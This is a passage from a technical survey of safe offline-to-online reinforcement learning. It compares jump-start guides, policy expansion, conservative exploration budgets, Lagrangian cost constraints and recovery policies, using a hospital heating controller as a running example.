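| AntMaze, large maze, diverse data | 100K | 4 | 34 |
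| AntMaze, large maze, diverse data | 1M | 68 | 68 |
| Adroit door | 100K | 50 | 29 |
| Adroit ball | 100K | 9 | 0 |

JSRL helped most when data were scarce and made no difference in these mazes with the full dataset. It hurt performance on the door and ball tasks, partly because the learner started without pretraining. Copying the pretrained networks into the learner raised the scores to 39 and 11, respectively. In simulated grasping with only 20 demonstrations, QT-Opt succeeded 91 percent of the time with JSRL and never without it.

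A variant that picks h at random for each episode did nearly as well in grasping, but worse in the mazes. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mostly from the good states the guide reaches, and less from the order in which the learner meets them. In a hospital the order matters a great deal, because a random h could let an untrained learner control most of the first day.

### Why late mistakes usually do less harm

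If the learner acts only at the end of an episode, its mistakes have little time to do damage. A mistake at the start can put the agent in unfamiliar states where even the old policy does badly for the rest of the episode, as Wang and colleagues point out. When every reward lies between 0 and r_max, handing over the last H − h of H steps can lower the return by at most

$$(H-h)\,r_{\max}.$$

Suppose a running robot earns the same reward at each of 1,000 steps. If the learner took over for the last 100 steps and fell over immediately, the robot would lose at most a tenth of its return.

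This reasoning assumes that rewards arrive steadily. The AntMaze robot earns nothing until it reaches the goal, so if the learner controls only the last ten steps and misses the goal, the whole episode earns nothing. Similarly, a rocket can descend perfectly and still crash in the last few meters. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the method to rocket landing because starting close to the goal makes success easier to find. A jump start can therefore offer the least protection against poor performance on the tasks where it most helps exploration.

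The bound also covers only one episode and one measure of harm. A hospital has no natural episodes, but suppose each day counts as one and the learner controls the final hour. If the learner lets a ward get cold by midnight, the guide starts the next day with a cold ward. The guide may be able to warm the ward again, but that won't cure a patient who has already become ill.

Shortening h can also disrupt the learner by changing the states in which it starts. The rocket study warns that this can undo what the learner has already learned. As a remedy, *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) picks h at random between zero and a ceiling that falls gradually. This gives the learner a smoother mix of starting states, but also some long turns early in training.

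### Automatic Jump-Start

JSRL needs a rule for when to shorten h. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, h falls when recent returns come within a set tolerance of the best so far. With a larger tolerance, the new policy takes control sooner. Policies pretrained on expert data did better with a small tolerance and those pretrained on medium-quality data with a larger one, so the right value depends on how good the guide is. Finding it means running the whole online phase several times.

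A more recent robot method has a similar problem. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) makes the teacher's guidance sparser as rewards rise and switches it off permanently once the average reward passes 3. The researchers chose that threshold because stuck runs often hovered around 2, but an engineer with a new building has no such runs to look at.

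Handing over control on a fixed schedule didn't work either. Wang and colleagues tried three schedule curves, each at four speeds, and performance fell severely with all of them.

Their own method, Automatic Jump-Start (AJS), replaces the average of recent returns with a learned estimate. Before fine-tuning, fitted Q evaluation estimates from the offline data how much the pretrained policy will earn from typical starting states. Call this estimate v₀. During fine-tuning, the evaluator keeps training on old and new data, and after each episode it estimates the value v of the current combination of guide and learner. The rule is then

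$$h \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; h - \frac{2T}{j}\Big) \quad \text{if } v \ge v_0,$$

where T is the length of an episode and j is the planned number of episodes. Otherwise h stays where it is.

With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, each passed check gives the learner four more steps, so it could take over completely after 250 episodes if it passed every check. In the hospital, with one episode per day for a year, each passed check would give the learner about eight more minutes. After ten passed checks it would control the last 79 minutes of the day, and it would need at least six months to control a whole day.

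An average of five returns can rise or fall by luck. The evaluator's estimate is steadier because it uses many more transitions, so Wang and colleagues could leave the tolerance at zero in every test. The formula sets the size of each reduction. This removes the need to tune the handover while patients are present, but someone still has to decide in advance how long learning will last.

The guide in AJS keeps learning with InAC, the cautious offline algorithm, while SAC trains the learner. InAC rarely loses much performance online, so the guide can improve slowly at little risk. But because the guide changes, it is no longer certain to keep the old winter behavior.

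Wang and colleagues compared the methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with three datasets each and 15 runs per combination. Averaged over these nine settings, AJS had only a slightly larger worst drop than InAC alone and a larger final improvement. SAC's final improvement was similar to that of AJS, but its drop was much larger. The JSRL variants with zero tolerance dropped slightly less than AJS but improved much less. Tuning the tolerance among 0, 5 and 10 percent helped JSRL, but in most cases it still did no better than AJS, which was not tuned.

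One of these variants differed from AJS only in using average returns instead of the evaluator. It also improved less than AJS, which is good evidence that AJS's gains come partly from the evaluator and not only from the slowly improving guide.

The handover depended on the quality of the guide. On HalfCheetah, the learner's share of the episode grew quickly with a guide trained on medium-quality data. With an expert guide, it settled below 100 of 1,000 steps. That is sensible when the guide is already nearly optimal, but it means AJS avoided the drop there largely by giving the learner little control.

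Two features of the rule could cause problems on other tasks. First, h never rises, so if performance falls after a handover, AJS stops handing over more control but doesn't take any back. Second, the evaluator has no built-in pessimism, so if it overestimates the learner's actions in unfamiliar states, the check will pass too early. The tests don't show how often this would happen on maze or kitchen tasks, because they covered only robot locomotion, where rewards are frequent and mistakes late in an episode do little harm.

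### Letting the critic choose between two policies

The guide and learner can also take turns within an episode. In policy expansion (PEX), from Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, a frozen pretrained policy and a new learner each propose an action at every step. The algorithm picks proposal i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a_i)/\eta\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(Q(s,a_j)/\eta\big)},$$

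where the temperature η sets how strongly the choice favors the higher value. The old policy stays in the pair permanently, so it can go on handling the states it handles well while the learner takes over elsewhere. In the runs that the researchers examined after training, control did pass back and forth between the two policies within an episode.

On a range of D4RL tasks, with five runs each, PEX outperformed the other methods overall, including JSRL, ordinary fine-tuning with IQL, and Lee and colleagues' ensemble with balanced replay. Its performance fell clearly when the researchers trained the old policy along with the new one, and fell greatly when they started with a new critic instead of the pretrained one. Removing the offline data from the buffer had less effect.

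The dependence on the critic is also a weakness. In the earlier state, the good action returns 8 and the bad one returns 1, but a pessimistic critic rates them at −2 and −4. The old policy proposes the good action and the learner proposes the bad one. With η at 1, the old policy's action is chosen 88 percent of the time, for an average return of 7.2. Then the agent tries the bad action once, and the critic's estimate for that action rises to −1.5. The old policy's share drops to 38 percent and the average return to 3.6, even though the old policy is as good as before.

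Recovery is quick in this case because the old policy still proposes the good action. A single trial raises that action's estimated value to 3 and the old policy's share to 99 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning would have to retrain the actor before it could recover.

The old policy offers almost no protection when the critic greatly overestimates a bad action. In the two-state example, the critic came to rate a worthless action at 18 and the best one at 5. If the learner proposed the worthless action and the old policy proposed the best one, the old policy's action would be chosen about two times in a million. This may help explain why PEX, too, lost performance from a near-optimal start in tests by Wang and colleagues.

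Like a frozen flow model, PEX would keep the hospital's old frost settings available all summer but rely on the critic to select them in November. The published version keeps the offline data in its training batches, so the critic would at least keep training on recorded frosty nights.

### A reward budget for exploration

*Conservative exploration* gives the old policy control by default and lets the learner act only when there is enough reward in reserve to cover the worst that could plausibly happen. It began with bandit problems, where a choice has no effect on later rounds. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10 percent below its usual revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the expected reward of the usual version and μ_i that of the version shown in round i, the *budget*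 after t rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_i - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

and it must never become negative. Here α is the share of reward that the company can afford to lose. Each round with the usual version adds αμ₀ to the budget.

If the old policy earns a reward of 10 per episode and α is 0.1, the total reward must stay at or above 9 times the number of episodes.

| Episodes so far | Total reward | Required total | Budget |
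|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with the old policy | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 1 more, with a new policy that earns 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 more with the old policy | 100 | 99 | 1 |

After nine baseline episodes, the agent can run one that may earn nothing. If it had explored after eight, its total could have been as low as 80, below the required 81. An episode that will earn at least 6 uses at most 3 of the budget, so three baseline episodes are enough to allow it. A policy sure to earn at least 9 needs no budget. The learner therefore gets more control as the evidence that it performs well gets stronger.

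The agent doesn't know the true rewards, so Wu and colleagues use confidence intervals, which are ranges that contain the true values with high probability. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the option with the highest upper limit, because that option might be the best. It tries this option only if a cautious estimate of the budget, calculated from the lower limits, stays at or above zero. Otherwise it plays the default.

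A simpler approach is to save up a budget large enough for the whole experiment before exploring. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 10 when α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 1. Conservative UCB instead adds a fixed term to the regret, and they prove that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable.

#### From single choices to whole policies

The guarantee is harder to obtain for a heating controller because its choices affect what happens next. In a bandit problem, running the default always adds to the budget. But if the learner has let a building get cold, the old policy may earn less reward than usual for hours, so switching back to it doesn't immediately rebuild the budget.

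Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to this setting. For episodes that all start in the same state s₀, their condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j}(s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}(s_0) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where π_j is the policy in episode j and π_b is the baseline. The condition uses expected returns because nobody could guarantee the actual ones. Even the best possible policy can have an unlucky week, and a condition on actual rewards would count that as a failure.

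CUCRL2 is an algorithm for tasks without episodes. It uses its experience to determine which models of the environment are still plausible. It plans a new policy using the most favorable of these models, then estimates the reward that policy would get under the least favorable one. If this estimate keeps the total reward above the limit, the new policy runs for a while. Otherwise, the baseline runs and the algorithm learns from the baseline's data.

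They tested CUCRL2 on a store that holds at most six items and must decide how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 always met the condition, while the same algorithm without the budget often broke it during the first 15,000 steps. Meeting the condition made CUCRL2 learn more slowly at first, especially with a small α. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does without the constraint.

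The guarantee holds with high probability, under assumptions that the store meets but the hospital doesn't. The number of states and actions must be finite and small enough for the algorithm to gather data on all of them. The main version also assumes that the baseline's performance is known. A hospital could estimate this from its logs, but only for conditions that haven't changed. For tasks without episodes, every policy must eventually be able to get from any state to any other, so the guarantee doesn't cover tasks where damage can be permanent. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) looks for a version that doesn't need a model of the environment, which would suit large problems better.

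#### What the total leaves unprotected

Even if every assumption held, the condition would limit only the running total. After nine good days in the hospital, it would allow one day with no reward. After ninety, it would allow ten such days in a row, with the wards cold throughout. Later good days can make up for a company's lost revenue, but not for a patient's ten days in a cold ward.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require every episode's expected return to stay above a threshold, so an agent cannot use high returns in earlier episodes to offset a poor one later. Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline with a more exploratory policy at each step, using only as much of the new policy as a pessimistic estimate permits. If κ is the loss allowed per episode, the added regret scales as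 1/κ², so halving κ quadruples the added regret. They also show that the baseline can come from an offline dataset if the dataset is large enough, but the proof requires finite states and actions.

A controller can meet a threshold on expected return and still fail badly on some days. If each day it had a one-in-ten chance of earning nothing and otherwise earned 10, its expected return would be 9 every day. It would meet a threshold of 9 but leave the wards cold about three days a month.

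Some bandit algorithms have stricter guarantees. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each choice's expected reward to be at least a set fraction of the baseline's. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), which has health care and investment in mind, applies its limit to the rewards the agent actually receives. This is feasible because its default option, unlike any heating policy, gives a known, constant reward, so luck doesn't affect the agent while it builds its reserve.

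RBGA, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, chooses between the guide's action and the learner's during the episode. It sets a budget for harm instead of reward, for example ten hours of cold wards, and subtracts each hour as it occurs. At every step of the guided phase, it estimates how much more harm would follow from each action if the learner chose all later actions. RBGA takes the guide's action if the estimated harm fits the remaining budget and isn't much higher than the estimate for the learner's action. Otherwise, it takes the learner's action if that estimate fits the budget. If neither fits, it takes the action with the lower estimate.

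With six hours used, four remain. If the estimates are five hours for the guide's action and three for the learner's, the learner acts. Unlike JSRL, RBGA doesn't rely on the old policy being the safer one, which makes sense when the environment may no longer match the data.

If the chosen action fits the budget and the current learner carries on from there, the expected total harm is at most the limit plus the largest error in the estimates. With a limit of ten cold hours and a largest error of three, the expected total could reach 13. RBGA trains the estimator from scratch on online data, so its errors are likely to be largest in the first weeks, when the learner also performs worst.

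## Can a limit on expected cost be kept through the transition?

A policy can breach a safety limit while its reward rises, and it can earn less reward without breaching any limit. Suppose the hospital's reward now depends only on energy use, and a separate *cost* counts the hours in which a ward is too cold. Letting a ward freeze to save fuel then raises both the reward and the cost, while overheating the building lowers the reward without adding to the cost.

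In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) pretrained policies under a cost limit of 20 per episode and fine-tuned them with an ordinary constrained algorithm. In BallCircle, where a ball earns reward for circling and incurs cost outside a boundary, the reward fell early on from 166 to 55 and the cost from 11 to 0. In HalfCheetah, the run would look successful if judged by reward alone, which rose from 113 to 1,696, but the cost rose from 17 to 181, nine times the limit.

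### Putting a price on cost

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The aim is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where J_R and J_C are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost. A *cost critic*, Q_c(s, a), estimates the cost still to come after an action. It learns by bootstrapping toward c + γQ_c(s′, a′), just as the ordinary critic does with rewards.

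The *Lagrange multiplier* λ turns cost into a penalty on reward. The actor shifts toward actions with a high Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a), and the algorithm regularly adjusts the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

Suppose the hospital allows ten cold hours a month and the current policy averages 14. If λ is 0.5 and the step size α is 0.05, the new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.05 × (14 − 10) = 0.7. Say the critics predict that an economical setting will earn −20 and lead to 14 cold hours, and that a warmer one will earn −22.4 and lead to 10. With the old multiplier, their scores are −27 and −27.4, so the actor favors the economical setting. With the new one, the scores are −29.8 and −29.4, so it favors the warmer setting.

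A fixed multiplier rarely suits the cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried five fixed values on a simulated drone. Under one limit, the two smallest values led to costs more than 16 times the limit, while the two largest brought the cost to zero but reduced reward. An adjustable multiplier can reach a suitable value, but it rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit.

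### Why a cautious policy can get stuck

During ordinary fine-tuning in BallCircle, the cost stayed far below the limit and the reward stayed low for a long time. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost critic. Most recorded behavior is safe, so the critic learns to predict near-zero costs for actions in the data. The offline algorithm they used, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), also trains it to assign high costs to actions missing from the data.

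Suppose an untried night setting would save 2 units of energy and cause half a cold hour, but the cost critic predicts 6 cold hours. With λ at 0.65, the penalty is 3.9, so the actor avoids the setting. The correct penalty would be about 0.3. Because the agent doesn't try the setting, it collects no data to correct the estimate.

This can't be the whole explanation in BallCircle. Chen and colleagues started ordinary fine-tuning with a multiplier of zero, which cannot rise while the cost is below the limit. While the multiplier is zero, the cost critic has no direct effect on the actor. The reward critic must have contributed to the problem too, possibly because CPQ counts future reward only from actions whose estimated cost is acceptable. Errors in the cost critic therefore distort the reward critic.

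The multiplier from offline training is not a useful starting point for online training. When Chen and colleagues pretrained with BEAR and a multiplier in BallCircle, the multiplier reached about 1,500, but online training needed about 0.65. They call this *Lagrange multiplier mismatch*. With their listed step size of 0.0001 and a cost of zero, each ordinary update would lower the multiplier by 0.002, so reaching 0.65 would take about 750,000 updates. A multiplier that started at zero would be too low. If the cost were 50 above the limit, the multiplier would take 130 updates to reach 0.65, and the policy could keep breaching the limit in the meantime.

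### Re-evaluating both critics

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, corrects the critics before the agent takes any online action. It holds the pretrained policy π₀ fixed and retrains both critics on the offline data without the penalties for unfamiliar actions. The target for the reward critic is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha_r \log \pi_0(a'|s')\big].$$

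The cost critic's target replaces r with c and uses its own weight, α_c. The logarithm raises both the reward and cost estimates where the policy is unsure which action to take. Chen and colleagues set α_r to 0.001 to encourage exploration through optimism about reward, and α_c to 0.0005 to estimate cost more accurately.

They prove that after K rounds the average error on the old policy's own states and actions is at most

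$$\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K \times (\text{initial error}).$$

C measures how well the data cover the old policy's behavior, and ε is each regression's error, which shrinks with more data. With γ at 0.99, 500 rounds remove more than 99 percent of the initial error. The bound doesn't apply to other actions the actor might switch to.

Chen and colleagues tested the critics by comparing their rankings with the rewards and costs that followed in simulation. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

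| Task and critic | Recorded starts, before | Recorded starts, after | Random starts, before | Random starts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, reward | −0.39 | 0.83 | −0.24 | 0.57 |
| BallCircle, cost | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun, reward | −0.51 | 0.83 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| CarRun, cost | −0.43 | 0.49 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

The pretrained reward critics had ranked familiar situations partly in reverse order, and re-evaluation largely fixed this. For random starts in CarRun, which the data may not cover, the rankings were still almost useless.

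Re-evaluation also left the critics' estimates for unfamiliar actions too optimistic. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it encourages exploration. Luo and colleagues, who re-evaluated reward critics in much the same way, saw performance fall sharply until they capped the values of other actions. Marvel has no such cap and relies on the multiplier to limit the effects of the optimism.

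An ablation in BallCircle supports the suspicion about the reward critic. Re-evaluating only the cost critic gave a final reward of 64, while re-evaluating only the reward critic gave 365. Re-evaluating both gave 511, and adding the logarithmic terms raised this to 604, all within the cost limit. In CarRun, however, re-evaluating only the reward critic pushed the cost well above the limit. Training new critics from scratch on the offline data failed in BallCircle, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 51.

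### A faster controller for the multiplier

The ordinary multiplier update adds up past violations. Marvel instead uses a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also responds to the current error and its rate of change:

$$\lambda_t = \max\big(0,\; K_p\,\tilde e_t + I_t + K_d\,D_t\big), \qquad I_t = \max(0,\; I_{t-1} + K_i\,e_t).$$

Here e_t is the latest cost minus the limit, and ẽ_t is a smoothed version of it. D_t is the recent rise in the smoothed cost, or zero if it has not risen. The K values, called gains, set the strength of each response.

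Suppose the cost has risen by 10 to reach 50, against a limit of 20, so both e_t and ẽ_t are about 30. With invented gains of K_p = 0.01, K_i = 0.001 and K_d = 0.01, and an accumulated term of 0.10 before this update, the multiplier becomes 0.30 + 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.53. The accumulated term alone would give 0.13. If the cost then settles at 20, the other two terms fall to zero and the multiplier falls to 0.13.

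Marvel also adapts the gains. After each update it multiplies K_p and K_i by

$$1 + 0.05\,\frac{\bar c - d}{\bar c},$$

where c̄ is the recent average cost. With a limit of 20, an average of 40 raises them by 2.5 percent, and an average of 16 lowers them by 1.25 percent. K_d grows when the cost fluctuates. Chen and colleagues used the same settings in every environment. With fixed gains, the average cost came close to the limit, but the cost at a given moment often exceeded it by a wide margin.

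### What happened to the cost

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel in ten simulated environments, with a cost limit of 20 and five runs in each. In most cases they pretrained with CPQ and then fine-tuned with SAC and a multiplier. They count each policy update as one step and collect three episodes per step, so 100 steps in BallCircle take 60,000 actions, as many decisions as the hospital makes in six weeks.

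The table gives reward and cost for some of the tests. "Early" is a fifth of the way through fine-tuning, which is 100 updates except in HalfCheetah, where it is 800. The plain warm start uses the pretrained networks without either remedy.

| Task | Pretrained | Marvel, early | Marvel, final | Warm start, early | Warm start, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 | 55 / 0.0 | 177 / 18.5 |
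| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 | 346 / 22.1 | 132 / 23.0 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 974 / 15.4 |
| CarRun, pretrained with BEAR | 270 / 17.0 | 410 / 60.0 | 511 / 19.2 | 399 / 38.1 | 205 / 50.1 |

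Marvel finished within the limit in all these tests, usually with a much higher reward than the warm start. But it didn't always stay within the limit during fine-tuning. In the last row, the policy started at a cost of 17, reached 60 after 100 updates, and ended at 19.

Offline training failed to keep the CPQ policy for CarRun within the cost limit. The policy had a cost of 72 before fine-tuning began, so it would have breached the limit as soon as it was deployed, even during a warmup with the policy frozen.

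Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can spike at the start of fine-tuning before the controller brings it down. Marvel got close to its best performance in BallCircle and CarCircle within 20 updates, so such a spike could be short in a simulation, but 20 updates of that size would take eight days in the hospital. The cost also went slightly over the limit later. With a better pretrained policy in BallCircle, it was 20.5 after 100 updates and 20.9 at the end, which Chen and colleagues call minor and easy to correct. In AntRun, Marvel did not significantly improve either reward or cost.

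The controller alone was not enough. When Chen and colleagues added it to JSRL and PEX, which keep the old policy as a guide, both had costs of about 120 or more and almost no reward after 100 updates in BallCircle. They also compared the best reward each method had reached with its total cost up to then, which includes harm during learning. Marvel reached a given reward with the least total cost.

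### Guides that are less safe than their students

The old policy may be a poor guide to safety even if it is good at the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Online Distillation*, note that records of real driving rarely contain collisions, so a policy trained on them learns little about avoiding collisions. But an agent that learns from scratch under a cost limit can get stuck among hazards before it has found much reward, and its buffer then fills with data from that spot.

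GOLD trains a decision transformer, a large sequence model that imitates recorded actions, and uses it as a JSRL-style guide for a small network that can run fast enough in a car. In the Car-Circle task, the transformer earned a reward of 450 with a cost of 40. The small network ended with a reward of 688 and a cost of 3, compared with 631 and 18 for the same algorithm without a guide. The guide led to a safer final policy, but it was given control at the start, and its cost was more than ten times that of the final policy. GOLD also gives cost a fixed weight in the reward, so its training doesn't adjust to a particular limit.

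*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) uses a *world model*, a network that predicts from camera images how the state, reward and cost will change after each action. This lets the policy learn from predicted experience as well as recorded data. Another network estimates the probability that the policy will avoid all violations from a given state onward. Training favors reward where this probability is high and lower cost where it is low.

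Online, FOSP freezes the old policy and trains a new one beside it, as PEX does. It tends to choose the action with the higher score

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}} - \frac{Q_c(s,a)}{C_{\max}},$$

where Q_max and C_max are the largest possible totals of reward and cost. An action with 60 percent of the maximum reward and 10 percent of the maximum cost scores 0.5. One with 90 percent of the reward and 30 percent of the cost scores 0.6, so FOSP is more likely to choose it, even if 30 percent is over the limit.

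Fine-tuning raised the reward and lowered the cost in all five simulated navigation tasks. In PointPush, the reward rose from 4 to 13 and the cost fell from 18 to 0.1. A real robot arm with unfamiliar obstacles still collided in 20 to 30 percent of trials after 40 updates, down from 50 to 60 percent before fine-tuning and 40 to 45 percent partway through. These collision rates come from 20 trials per task.

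Cao and colleagues also found that FOSP became too aggressive when trained on mostly safe data, because its world model predicted costs poorly, and too cautious when trained on mostly unsafe data. Hospital logs are mostly safe, so FOSP might be too aggressive there. CPQ adds a penalty on unfamiliar actions, which can make it too cautious with similar data.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested RBGA, which chooses between guide and learner according to the cost budget left in the episode. On four tasks in which two robot hands pass an object, with a cost limit of 30 and three runs each, RBGA kept the cost close to the limit and performed best overall. It met the limit sooner than a version without the budget. But RBGA first had to fill its buffer and train its cost estimator, so the budget took effect only after about 1.3 million simulated steps, which would take two and a half years at one decision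 a minute.

Their guarantee for the combined policy is also loose. When costs are not discounted, its expected cost can exceed the limit by the learner's own excess plus

$$(\zeta + 2\varepsilon)\,\frac{H_g}{2},$$

where H_g is the maximum number of guided steps, ζ is the extra cost allowed for each guide action, and ε is the largest estimation error. Yu and colleagues start with H_g at 75 and set ζ to 1. Even with perfect estimates, the bound allows 37.5 of extra cost, more than the entire limit of 30. This is a worst case, and it shrinks to zero as the guide hands over control.

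### Changing the limit after pretraining

Suppose the hospital decides after pretraining to allow fewer cold hours. A policy trained for the old limit may have no data on how to meet the new one. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the limit an input to the policy instead of part of its training objective. Its sequence model receives the limit and the allowance left in the episode, then generates several actions with expected returns. The agent discards any action that a cost predictor finds likely to exceed the allowance, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected return.

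SaFormer was tested on HalfCheetah, with total motor torque as the cost, after all recordings with a cost below 3,928 were removed. With a limit of 3,700, the pretrained model still averaged a cost of 4,046. During fine-tuning, SaFormer targets a tighter limit than required and labels each stored episode with its actual cost. An episode that targeted 3,600 but had a cost of 3,750 becomes a correct example of how to stay within 3,750.

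The pretrained model missed six of the nine limits tested. After 200 new episodes, it met all nine, with an average cost of 3,656 under the 3,700 limit. But SaFormer learned to meet the tighter limits by practicing before it could meet them. At one episode per day, the hospital would need more than six months of practice, during which patients could be cold for longer than the new limit allows.

### What an average permits

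A limit on expected cost, like a threshold on expected return, permits rare disasters. If the hospital allows an average of ten cold hours a month, a policy can meet the limit with none in 49 months out of 50 and 500 in the other.

Such uneven costs are common. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that one violation often leads to more. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger soon afterward.

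Rare disasters can also leave the multiplier too low. Suppose the bad month brings 700 cold hours, so the policy averages 14 a month, which exceeds the limit. If the algorithm collects three months of data for each update, as Marvel collects three episodes, about 94 percent of the batches will contain no bad month. The measured cost in those batches will be zero, so the multiplier will fall or stay at zero even though the policy is unsafe.

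Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ at 0.99 and one decision a minute, a ward being cold 200 minutes from now counts only 13 percent as much as it being cold now. The hospital could count all hours equally, but it would then need to predict cost accurately over much longer periods.

A stricter approach sets a limit on expected future cost in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this requires a multiplier for each state, which a network has to approximate because there are infinitely many states. Raising the multiplier in one state can then change it in others, which worsens the oscillations of ordinary multiplier methods. Any multiplier affects the policy only through training, so stopping a dangerous action that the current policy is about to take requires a check on each action before the agent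 carries it out.

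## Can dangerous actions be blocked while the agent learns?

One way to check each action is to use a predictor to estimate the risk of a cold ward before a setting reaches the hospital's boiler. If the risk is too high, a backup policy chooses the setting instead. The learning policy can then propose bad settings without causing harm, as long as the predictor detects them and the backup policy chooses better ones.

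### A safety critic and a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The *task policy* learns only to earn reward, and the *recovery policy* learns only to avoid violations. A *safety critic* decides which of them acts by estimating the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

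Here c is 1 if the state already violates the limit, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The discount and the threshold determine how early the warning comes. In one simulated task, a gripper had to lift a block without toppling its neighbors, with a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25. A violation that is certain to happen in four steps has a value of 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, which triggers the recovery policy, but one five steps away has a value of only 0.24. In the hospital, four steps would be four minutes, probably too little time to warm a cooling ward. A discount closer to 1 gives earlier warnings, but when Thananjeyan's team raised it too far, high risk estimates spread over so many states that the critic's values barely separated safe states from dangerous ones.

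The safety critic needs examples of violations. For the block task, the researchers recorded 20,000 transitions, 363 of which were violations, by steering the gripper toward the blocks and adding random movements. The method performed well with as few as 1,000 transitions, but much worse without pretraining.

The recovery policy also complicates the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes shutting the boiler down, but the recovery policy keeps it on and the ward stays warm. If the buffer records only that the boiler stayed on, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes a shutdown and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore stores the outcome under the proposed action. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed the task. However, the relabeling may also teach the task policy that proposing a shutdown is harmless, which would be dangerous if someone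 later removed the safety critic.

Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. On the block task, at least 95 percent of the remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so either the warning came too late or the policy couldn't escape. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the recovery policy was not in control, because the safety critic had missed the danger.

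### FARL

In most of these tests, the task policy started untrained. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to a pretrained robot policy, fine-tuned with the small on-policy steps of Uni-O4. The method, FARL, is meant to prevent *intervention-requiring failures*, which a person has to put right, such as a broken glass, an object out of reach or an arm that has hit something. Missing a target does not count as such a failure if the robot can try again.

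FARL needs three kinds of demonstrations. Task demonstrations, which show successful attempts, train the task policy. Recovery demonstrations, which show how to get out of a near-failure, train the recovery policy. Failure demonstrations, which show actions that end in failure, are combined with the task demonstrations to train a world model.

The world model compresses the current state into a code z and predicts how the code will change after each action and whether a failure will occur. Before the robot moves, the model simulates the next H steps under the current task policy and adds up the predicted failures:

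$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\, C_\theta(z_i, a_i)$$

C_θ is close to 1 when the model predicts a failure at that step and close to 0 when it doesn't. If C_H exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy's action replaces the proposed one. In a made-up example with a discount of 0.9, predictions of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 give C_H = 0 + 0.09 + 0.32 = 0.41, so a threshold of 0.3 would block the action.

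The world model and the recovery policy stay frozen online. Li and colleagues explain that failure data are too scarce to fine-tune the recovery policy, and they observed safer exploration on the real robot when they kept it frozen. The risk estimates still change during training because the model simulates what the current task policy would do.

#### FailureBench

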